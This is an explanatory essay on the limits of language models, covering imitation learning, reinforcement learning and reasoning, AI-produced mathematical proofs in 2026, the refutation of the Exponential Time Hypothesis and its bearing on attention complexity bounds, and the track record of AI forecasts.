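Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model can outplay the people it imitates without any reward for winning. They trained transformers to predict the next move in transcripts of human chess games, and limited each model's data to players below a certain rating. Models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 reached a rating of around 1,500.

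They did this by changing how the program draws moves. Normally it picks each move with the probability the model assigns. At a "temperature" $\tau$ below 1, it raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one, which favours the most likely moves. Suppose players in some position choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A model that copies these odds also plays the best move 40% of the time, but at a temperature of 0.5 this rises to 73%, and near zero to almost 100%.

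The effect is like MAKER's voting. When the players' mistakes are scattered, the best move wins the vote, but if 60% of the players make the same mistake, the model will make it every time. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them, and the researchers suspected that these players' choices were not varied enough. Voting can select only from moves that at least some of the players would consider.

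### Whether rewards add ability or only reveal it

Training on checkable answers could take a model past this limit, because it rewards any method that works, including one that no person has used. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, questioned whether it does so in practice. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with rewards beat their base models on the first attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both had enough attempts.

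A simple example shows how this can happen. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem, it solves it at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, and training produces a model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model does far better with one attempt per problem. With 161 or more attempts per problem, the base model can be expected to solve more of the problems at least once, because it can still solve the ones the trained model no longer can.

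Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. They concluded that a base model limits what its trained version can do. Distillation, in which one model learns from the output of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

Critics replied that many attempts give a model many chances to guess. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks at random has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, and found that the trained models then kept their lead over the base models. But guessing can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' rare successes and found valid reasoning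 in most of them.

Other researchers trained for longer or chose the problems differently. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that after more than 2,000 training steps on varied problems, their model solved some kinds of puzzle that its base model failed however many attempts they gave it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond its base. As with the lists of swaps in the shell game, a model can earn rewards on short problems that it would almost never earn on long ones. If it gets each step right 10% of the time, it solves a twenty-step problem once in $10^{20}$ attempts but a two-step problem 1% of the time. If rewards for the short problems raise its accuracy to 90% per step, it will solve the twenty-step problem 12% of the time.

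Whether training adds ability or only surfaces it depends partly on how many attempts count. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so with unlimited attempts even an untrained network could in principle write any proof. By that standard, no training could add ability. Yue and colleagues used hundreds of attempts, which a developer could afford, so their results are informative. They are good evidence that the training methods of early 2025 mostly made existing skills more reliable, but they do not establish a limit on what such training can do.

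### Learning that continues

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, doubts that imitation can teach a model to go on learning. Suppose a program learns chess by adjusting ten million internal weights after every game. A network trained on the program's moves at one stage can copy how the program played at that stage. To copy the program's next million games, including how it improves, the network would have to keep track of how all ten million weights change. The network's own weights are fixed after training, so it would have to track those changes in the text it writes and the temporary calculations it makes while running. In effect it would be running one learning algorithm inside another, and Byrnes thinks imitation is very unlikely to produce that.

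People resemble the chess program in this respect. Someone who spends five years mastering a new field develops new habits of thought as well as learning more facts. If Byrnes is right, a language model can make good use of what it learned in training and what fits in its context window, but cannot build up expertise over years as a person does.

Byrnes's argument is about mechanism, and no theorem supports it. Lewandowski and colleagues' proof of universality shows that a model with an unlimited string could run a learning algorithm by writing out every step, so such learning is not impossible in principle. It would be extremely slow, though, and Byrnes argues that nobody should expect training to produce a practical version. Developers could also keep adjusting a model's weights while people use it. This is compatible with his argument, because the learning would come from the adjustments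 rather than from imitation, but to a user the system would still have learned.

Notes may also replace more of this learning than the argument implies. A mathematician who proves a lemma can rely on it later without remembering the proof, and a model can do the same with a library of checked lemmas. It is unclear how far this extends to fields without such self-contained results.

### The mathematics of 2026

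Open problems are a good test of whether a model can go beyond the text it learned from, because nobody has written down the answers. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that the models of the time were overall at about the level of a contest problem. Alberto (2026), in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, notes that this judgement was out of date by May.

That month an internal OpenAI model settled a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946: among $n$ points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly the same distance apart? Equally spaced points in a row give $n-1$ such pairs, and suitable grids give a number that grows slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any $\varepsilon>0$ the number eventually stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with more than $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, for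 some fixed $\delta>0$. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes Noga Alon of Princeton calling this "arguably the best known problem" in its field. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that within a week people had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture.

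A sceptic could still say that a computer searched for an example and found one. Andrew Blumberg said this in July, after Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when a system of polynomials can be reversed. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, he observes that there are a great many polynomials and that machines are good at checking them.

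The results OpenAI released on October 6 made this explanation much less plausible. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems, or 21%. Most of the rest are general proofs. OpenAI describes 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results. In the first days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. The model failed on most of the 4,000 problems it received, but it usually had only a standard prompt.

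thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, lists the Unique Games Conjecture among the most important. Imagine a long list of equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, such as $x-y=3$, with arithmetic that wraps around as on a clock. If all the equations can hold together, a solution is easy to find, because choosing one unknown determines every unknown connected to it. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the task becomes very hard if a few equations must fail. For a clock with enough hours, it is NP-hard even to tell a list in which 99% of the equations can hold from one in which at most 1% can.

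OpenAI's model proved this, and a Lean version accompanied the proof. A method from the 1990s for dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The proof implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

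The same release included a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all have real part ½. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas nobody had previously excluded a strip of any fixed width. Leech and colleagues are less impressed by the result's originality, since the paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

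Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis followed in November. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi reproduces a letter in which Alpöge explains who did what. Mathematicians have long had proofs of a similar hypothesis in a simpler setting, and Stepanov's depends on counting zeros with multiplicity. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge had seen how to combine two ideas in a toy problem and guided the project to the matching situation. Claude then proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. It suggested $\sqrt X$ lifts for a sum of length $X$, so a sum of length one million would need a thousand. Alpöge chose this as the detail most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

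The proof was therefore a collaboration, and it does not show what Claude would have done alone. It does show a model contributing a decisive idea that its expert partner had not had. In March, Terence Tao had said that mathematicians prize this problem partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls the remark, and adds that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say how many of its ideas will be useful elsewhere. People have since shortened it from 17 million lines of Lean to 300,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

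Famous successes could still be a misleading sample. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) addressed this by ranking open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The ranking measures how much mathematicians write about a problem, which is not quite the same as how hard or important it is, but it doesn't depend on which results AI companies chose to advertise. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the results from AI and a quarter of those from people over the past decade, so AI did not rely on them unusually heavily.

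These results refute the claim that a model trained on human text cannot find out things that no human knew. A weaker claim is that models only recombine human ideas, and there is some evidence for it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognises one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. But Sauer also calls the solutions "deeply creative" and recalls the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. If recombining human ideas is enough to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, then being able to do only that does not limit a model much.

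### What sceptics can still say

Mathematics suits language models unusually well because a program can check a proof. The newsletter Understanding AI suggests that models may solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The failures on Epoch AI's staff tasks and METR's test-design task support this possibility. No known theorem confines models to checkable work, but they have improved fastest where developers can reward them automatically, and it is reasonable to doubt that they will improve as quickly elsewhere.

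In the experimental sciences the data processing inequality does apply. Theorems of arithmetic follow from its axioms, but the mass of an undiscovered particle or the side effects of a new drug can't be derived from any text. Defector's essay argues that fields become harder for AI as they depend more on experiment. A model can propose better experiments and learn from the results, but a person or machine has to carry them out. Human scientists would face the same limit if they only read.

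Models also need far more text than people do. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred thousand times as much. The comparison leaves out everything a child sees and touches. The need for so much text doesn't limit what a model can eventually do on subjects with plenty of data, but it is a stronger reason to doubt what models can do on subjects where little data exists and nobody can generate more.

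Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who doubts that current methods are close to human-level intelligence, asks whether language models create new concepts. A proof can be new even if every concept in it is familiar. The group was a new concept that arose from work on polynomial equations and later became essential to the study of crystals and subatomic particles. The construction that impressed Moshkovitz and the chain of theta lifts are plausible candidates for new concepts, and people were using the unit-distance technique within days. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*, the computer scientist Amnon Shashua adds Claude's November proof of Valiant's hypothesis, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and says no human mathematician would have thought to use the tools that Claude chose. But surprising tools are not necessarily new concepts. The value of groups became clear over decades, as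 mathematicians found uses that the inventors had not foreseen, and the oldest of these AI results is about six months old.

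## Limits that assumed a conjecture which AI then refuted

Some bounds on language models hold only if an unproven conjecture is true. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted one of the most widely used conjectures of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), along with a stronger version called SETH. Researchers had used SETH to argue that the computation needed to run a transformer must grow roughly with the square of the length of its text.

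### Switches and rules

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether $n$ on/off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule gives conditions on at most three switches, such as "switch 4 is on, switch 7 is off or switch 9 is on", and is satisfied if at least one condition holds. The obvious method is to try all $2^n$ settings, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 switches. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026), the best method as of August 2026 took about $1.307^n$ steps, or some 400 billion for 100 switches.

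Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It states that for some fixed number $c$ above 1, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in fewer than about $c^n$ steps. Under ETH, researchers might lower 1.307 to 1.2, but they could not keep lowering it towards 1. SETH, which concerns longer rules, states that for every base below 2, even 1.9999, no algorithm achieves that base once the rules are long enough. Trying every setting would then be nearly the best anyone can do.

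Both hypotheses are much stronger than P ≠ NP, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. They also concern the worst case, while programs often solve practical SAT problems very efficiently, according to lecture notes from MIT CSAIL.

### Why attention seemed to need quadratic time

Attention compares every position in a text with every other, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. But an algorithm might be able to compute the result without making them all.

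Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed in 2023 that this depends on how large the numbers in the queries and keys are. If all the scores are small, $e^x$ is close to $1+x$. With one value $v_j$ per position, the main sum in attention becomes

$$\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}v_j\;\approx\;\sum_j v_j+q\cdot\sum_j v_jk_j.$$

Neither sum on the right involves the query, so a program can compute both once and reuse them for every position. The total work then grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $n^2$. Larger scores need more terms, but for vectors whose length is proportional to $\log n$, the method stays fast as long as their entries grow more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$. Alman and Song proved that once the entries reach that size, an algorithm taking $n^{1.99}$ steps, or $n$ to any other fixed power below 2, would refute SETH.

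The orthogonal-vectors problem connects switches to attention. Given two lists of $n$ vectors made of 0s and 1s, the task is to determine whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second never have a 1 in the same position.

1. **From SAT to vectors.** Divide $N$ switches into two halves. For each setting of one half, write a vector with one entry per rule: 0 if that half already obeys the rule, and 1 if it does not. Two half-settings together obey every rule exactly when their vectors never share a 1. Each list has $n=2^{N/2}$ vectors, so an algorithm that took $n^{1.9}$ steps would solve SAT in about $2^{0.95N}$, or $1.93^N$. SETH rules this out for long enough rules.
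2. **From vectors to attention.** Use the first list, with its signs reversed, as queries, and the second list as both keys and values. The score of a pair is then minus the number of shared 1s, so the best possible score is 0. If we multiply the scores by $\beta$ before applying softmax, the output gives a weighted average of the original scores that is within $(\ln n)/\beta$ of the best one. With $\beta=4\ln n$ the difference is at most a quarter, and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the best score exactly.

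The second step follows a short argument in Huang and Chen's *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026). For a million tokens, $\beta$ is about 55. Splitting this factor equally between queries and keys, $\sqrt{\beta}$ each, gives entries of about 7.4. These entries grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$, the rate at which Alman and Song's fast method stops working.

*Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) allowed much larger numbers but kept the vectors short. Softmax gives almost no weight to keys that score far below the best one, so the paper's algorithm uses a geometric data structure to add up only the contributions of high-scoring keys. It takes about $n^{2-1/d}$ steps for vectors of any fixed length $d$.

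They also proved that under SETH this saving must disappear if $d$ grows with $n$, even extremely slowly. The growth rate in their theorem depends on how many times one must take the logarithm of $n$ to reach 1, which is at most five for every $n$ up to $2^{65536}$.

The algorithm would save little in practice. GPT-3's attention heads use vectors of $d=128$ numbers, so for a million tokens the algorithm would reduce the work by a factor of $n^{1/128}$, or only 1.11. In November 2026 Huang and Chen improved the exponent to $2-2/(\lfloor d/2\rfloor+1)$, which raises the factor to 1.53. Neither figure includes the overheads that the formulas leave out.

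Alman and Hantao Yu used the same kind of reasoning in 2024 to limit what faster alternatives to transformers can do. One task they considered is finding the two documents in a large set that are most alike, or least alike. If each document is represented as a list of the words it contains, two documents with no word in common are a pair of orthogonal vectors. A transformer can do such tasks, but under the conjecture no algorithm can do them in much less than quadratic time, so a model that always runs faster than that, such as the state-space model Mamba, cannot do them. The limit applies to total running time, so the theorem would not cover a fast model that wrote enough intermediate steps to stop being subquadratic.

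### Two refutations on the same day

OpenAI and Anthropic announced their refutations within hours of each other on October 26. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that both models had found their proofs on October 16, and that both companies had checked them in Lean. For any fixed rule length, the algorithms take

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

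steps. The exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of $n$, so the running time eventually falls below $c^n$ for every $c$ above 1. This refutes ETH, and SETH with it. For OpenAI's result, the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker running time, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, but that is still enough.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's two methods with an example of three switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight possible settings obey both rules. Both rules involve switch 2, so we can't count the settings for each rule separately and multiply.

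The method introduces an adjustable number, $T$, and replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend of $(1-T)$ times switch 2 plus $T$ times switch 3. A setting scores 1 on a rule it obeys and 0 otherwise, though blends can give other scores. Multiplying each setting's two scores and adding the results over all eight settings gives $5-2T$.

At $T=1$ the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits in two. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, which gives a total of 3 × 1 = 3. The line has a slope of −2, so following it back to $T=0$ gives 5, the answer to the original puzzle. For larger puzzles the line becomes a polynomial curve. The algorithm computes points and rates of change on the curve at dial positions where the puzzle almost splits into small groups, then uses them to calculate the curve's value at $T=0$.

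Simpler proofs appeared within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Impagliazzo and Paturi helped organise a review of the results with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis in public. In an interview in The Standard (2026), Paturi said he was surprised but thought that the research built around ETH would not simply disappear. Williams felt vindicated. Impagliazzo was less happy because he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof.

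### How far the algorithms are from use

The new algorithms overtake older methods only on extremely large inputs. Even for $n=10^{32}$, the fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is about one half, and the algorithm multiplies it by a constant. Dias and Lima traced the constants in OpenAI's other method, which has the better bound. They found that, for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, its proof guarantees that it beats trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits.

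Anthropic's algorithm does somewhat better. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, compared it with the best earlier methods for counting solutions when there are as many rules as switches. The original version needed about $2^{33858}$ rules to beat them. Majdoddin lowered this to about $2^{420}$, which is still far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm of the same general design can beat earlier methods on 3-SAT with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ switches.

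ETH was therefore false as a claim about how solving time grows as puzzles get arbitrarily large, but its refutation does not yet help anyone solve an actual puzzle. Impagliazzo expects no immediate consequences for most people and no threat to current encryption, although he said future extensions of the result might require stronger encryption.

### What became of the theorems that assumed ETH

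Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers had assumed ETH, according to GeekWeek. NDTV reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said about 50 of his own might become irrelevant or need another look. The proofs in all these papers are still valid, since each shows only that a conclusion follows if ETH holds. If ETH is false, the proof no longer supports the conclusion, which may be true or false.

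Some limits that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) were false. In Cluster Editing, the task is to add or delete at most $k$ links in a network so that it splits into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. Cao and Chen had conjectured that an algorithm could solve this in a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than $k$. Other researchers then showed that no such algorithm exists if ETH is true. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now gives one. The algorithm did not follow directly from the 3-SAT result and needed a new argument to connect the two problems.

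Many other bounds survive in a weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recommends going back to a hypothesis from 1990, which rules out only algorithms that take $2^{n^c}$ steps for some fixed $c$ below 1, such as $2^{n^{0.99}}$. The new algorithms are too slow to refute it. For example, *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network that together touch every link, among the problems that gain subexponential algorithms. The old bound for vertex cover is therefore gone, but under the 1990 hypothesis the problem still cannot be solved in $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps.

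### Whether the attention bounds still stand

The 1990 hypothesis does not support the bounds on attention. A much faster attention algorithm would make it possible to solve SAT in roughly $2^{0.95N}$ steps, which that hypothesis allows. The bounds now depend on the orthogonal-vectors conjecture itself, which states that no algorithm solves the orthogonal-vectors problem in $n^{1.99}$ steps, or $n$ to any other fixed power below 2, once the length of the vectors is a large enough multiple of $\log n$.

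That conjecture is still open, as *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) confirmed in November. SETH implies the conjecture, but the conjecture does not imply SETH. The new algorithms need a formula with relatively few switches, and an arbitrary pair of lists does not come from such a formula.

Huang and Chen have already restated the attention bounds on this basis. If the orthogonal-vectors conjecture holds, attention takes nearly quadratic time whenever the length of the vectors grows without limit, however slowly. This conclusion is slightly stronger than the one Gupta and colleagues drew from SETH.

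Brunner and colleagues say that a relative of SETH also remains open. It allows rules of any length, whereas the new algorithms work only when the length has a fixed maximum. If this conjecture is true, then by the two steps above, no attention algorithm can run in $n^{1.99}$ steps multiplied by any fixed power of the vectors' length.

Still, the refutation of two related conjectures is a reason to trust the orthogonal-vectors conjecture less than before. In October, Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted the conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, another 2026 paper, refutes the second. The 3SUM algorithm takes $n^{1.9992}$ steps instead of $n^2$, which for a billion numbers is a saving of less than 2%. An equally small improvement would refute the orthogonal-vectors conjecture but make no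 noticeable difference to anyone running a language model.

Chukhin also proved part of the conjecture without any unproven assumptions. Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need nearly $n^2$ gates to solve the problem, for vectors somewhat longer than a multiple of $\log n$. Ordinary algorithms can do things that such circuits cannot, such as compute parity, so the result is only modest evidence about ordinary algorithms.

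Even if the attention bounds are true, they concern the worst case and very accurate answers. Developers can use approximations that work well on real text. They can also run the full quadratic computation, so these bounds affect how much computation a long text needs more than what a transformer can do with it.

### Which other limits depend on a conjecture

The refutations do not affect most of the limits on learning and language models. The table also includes two older results. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network of three units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that an efficient method for learning every Boolean formula would break RSA encryption.

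| Assumption | Limits that rest on it |
|---|---|
| None | Perceptrons and parity; hard attention and parity; composing functions with a fixed number of layers; errors guaranteed by diagonalisation; false statements by calibrated models; Gold's theorem on learning languages |
| TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | Tracking five shuffled objects in a single pass |
| Orthogonal-vectors conjecture | Attention in much less than quadratic time; document comparison by faster designs |
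| P ≠ NP | Writing exactly the texts that pass a test, one token at a time; fitting a three-unit network to any set of examples |
| NP ⊄ BPP | The Ingenia Theorem, which covers learning from every efficient source |
| Secure cryptography | Learning every Boolean formula, or every efficiently computable rule |

The assumptions in the lower half of the table are not equally safe. Secure cryptography implies P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP could hold even if every known encryption system failed, because encryption needs problems that are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst ones. A limit also isn't more important just because it needs no assumption. Blum and Rivest's theorem is probably as safe as P ≠ NP, yet developers still train networks with billions of weights, because they need good weights for real data rather than a method that works for every possible set of examples.

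### How much confidence a conditional bound can pass on

Suppose a theorem shows that a conclusion $C$ follows from an assumption $A$. The probability of the conclusion is then

$$P(C)=P(A)+(1-P(A))\,P(C\mid\text{not }A).$$

The theorem gives only the first term. Any confidence in $C$ beyond $P(A)$ has to come from other reasons to think $C$ would hold even if $A$ were false.

In an invented example, a researcher in September 2026 gave SETH a 90% chance of being true. If SETH failed, the researcher would still have given the orthogonal-vectors conjecture a 60% chance, and if both failed, would have given the quadratic bound on attention a 25% chance. The bound's probability is therefore $0.6+0.4\times0.25=0.7$ without SETH, and was $0.9+0.1\times0.7=0.97$ while SETH was still open. The refutation of SETH lowers the researcher's confidence in the bound from 97% to 70%, and a refutation of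 the orthogonal-vectors conjecture would lower it to 25%. With any sensible numbers, confidence falls when an assumption fails, and how far it falls depends on what other support the conclusion has.

The calculation also shows why the strength of the evidence for ETH matters. Hundreds of theorems assumed ETH without testing it. They did provide some indirect evidence, because a fast algorithm for any of the problems they covered would have refuted ETH, and for decades nobody found one. But these failures were not independent, since researchers had tried many of the same techniques on all of the problems. In Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, Williams says he doubted SETH because other NP-complete problems had algorithms faster than exhaustive search, and he saw no reason why SAT should be special. His own attempts to refute SETH failed, but he used what he learned from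 them to solve other problems.

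## How far forecasts of language models missed, in both directions

Most people who doubted language models made predictions rather than offering theorems. If a forecaster writes down a number before anyone knows the outcome, we can measure how wrong it was.

### Two contests that underestimated progress

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest to predict the best scores on four AI tests. One was MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems that his research group had created. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. Forecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022, and about 52% by 2025. On the last day before the first deadline, Google released a result of 50.3%, close to what the forecasters had expected for 2025.

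The forecasters missed by less on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, where they expected 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%. Both results were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. They were nearly right about a video recognition test. On the fourth test, which measures how well image classifiers resist pictures altered to fool them, they expected 70.4% and the best system reached 66.6%.

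The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average prize was about $20 per question. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to forecast MATH scores for 2026. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety had given only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score even in 2026. Steinhardt himself had been surprised by how fast the Hypermind forecasters expected progress to be, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

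A larger contest in 2022 had similar results. Its 169 participants were either experts in the subjects covered or "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 questions whose answers are now known. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the experts 8.6%.

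### Scoring a surprise

A log score turns such misses into numbers. If a forecaster gave probability $p$ to what then happened, the penalty in bits is

$$-\log_2 p.$$

A forecaster who was certain and right loses nothing, and one who gave the outcome a 50% chance loses one bit. The superforecasters gave the olympiad outcome a 2.3% chance, so they lose $-\log_2 0.023\approx5.4$ bits, which is about as improbable as a fair coin landing heads five or six times in a row. The experts lose 3.5 bits.

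Under this score, forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 20% chance, reporting 20% gives an expected penalty of 0.72 bits. Reporting 2.3% gives 1.12, because the large penalty if the event happens outweighs the small gain if it doesn't. If no AI had won gold by then, the superforecasters would have been penalised 0.03 bits and the experts 0.13. The superforecasters' lower figure was the better one to give only if the true chance was below about 5%.

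The same contest had three other questions about how well language models would do on tests, including QuALITY, which measures comprehension of long passages. Each cell below gives the probability that a group assigned to the actual outcome, followed by the penalty.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% (3.4 bits) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) |
| MMLU | 7.2% (3.8 bits) | 25% (2.0 bits) |
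| QuALITY | 20.1% (2.3 bits) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% (5.4 bits) | 8.6% (3.5 bits) |

The superforecasters lost about 15 bits in total and the experts about 9. If the four outcomes were independent, a loss of 15 bits would correspond to a one in 32,000 event. But better models raise all four scores at once, so the four misses are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Even a very good forecaster would lose some bits on the first three questions, because a test score can land in many ranges.

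These forecasters had no general bias against new technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of at least thirty. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

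### Forecasts for 2023, 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did better once they had seen how fast scores could rise. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for the following June. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, he slightly overestimated the MATH result, which was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and slightly underestimated the MMLU result, which was at the 66th.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025:

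| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
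| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for the five tests were mostly close, though some respondents had the advantage of answering after OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record to 24%. The large misses were on revenue and public concern. Respondents were unusually bullish, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. Yet they predicted only about half the revenue that the three companies reached, and three times as much public concern as there was. Respondents who expected such machines only after 2030 were about as accurate on the tests as those who expected them sooner.

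Some forecasts overestimated AI progress in 2025. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, but the actual figure was 74.5%. Its forecasters later judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, as quoted in Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026).

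Predictions about everyday abilities are harder to score than predictions about tests. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten such predictions that its author made in January, five with a probability of about 80% and five with about 20%. If those probabilities were right, about five of the ten should come true by the end of December. By August 13, the author counted two as clearly met, one as probably met and one as arguably met. The other six were still open.

 

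Models had finished two Pokémon games and solved the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad, both of which the author had thought likely. A model could probably make a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt. The author had given models a 20% chance of writing a publishable mathematics paper from scratch, and judged that they had beaten this prediction "in spirit" because they had found the proofs, though they might not explain them well enough. Nobody had reported a model planning a child's birthday party, and planning a wedding with 100 guests was clearly still out of reach. Overall, the author judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

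One of the open predictions was about the strategy game Slay the Spire 2, which models were still playing badly in August. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the best models were winning over 90% of Slay the Spire runs at the basic difficulty. The prediction used a higher standard, the win rate of a top player with 50 hours of practice.

### What named sceptics predicted

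In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that some simple facts appear in no text, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn them. His example was that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 OpenAI's models were answering questions about this example correctly. Their training data may have included it by then, but they could also answer variations on it. A model can learn the rule without a text that states it, because many stories mention drinks that spill when somebody bumps a table.

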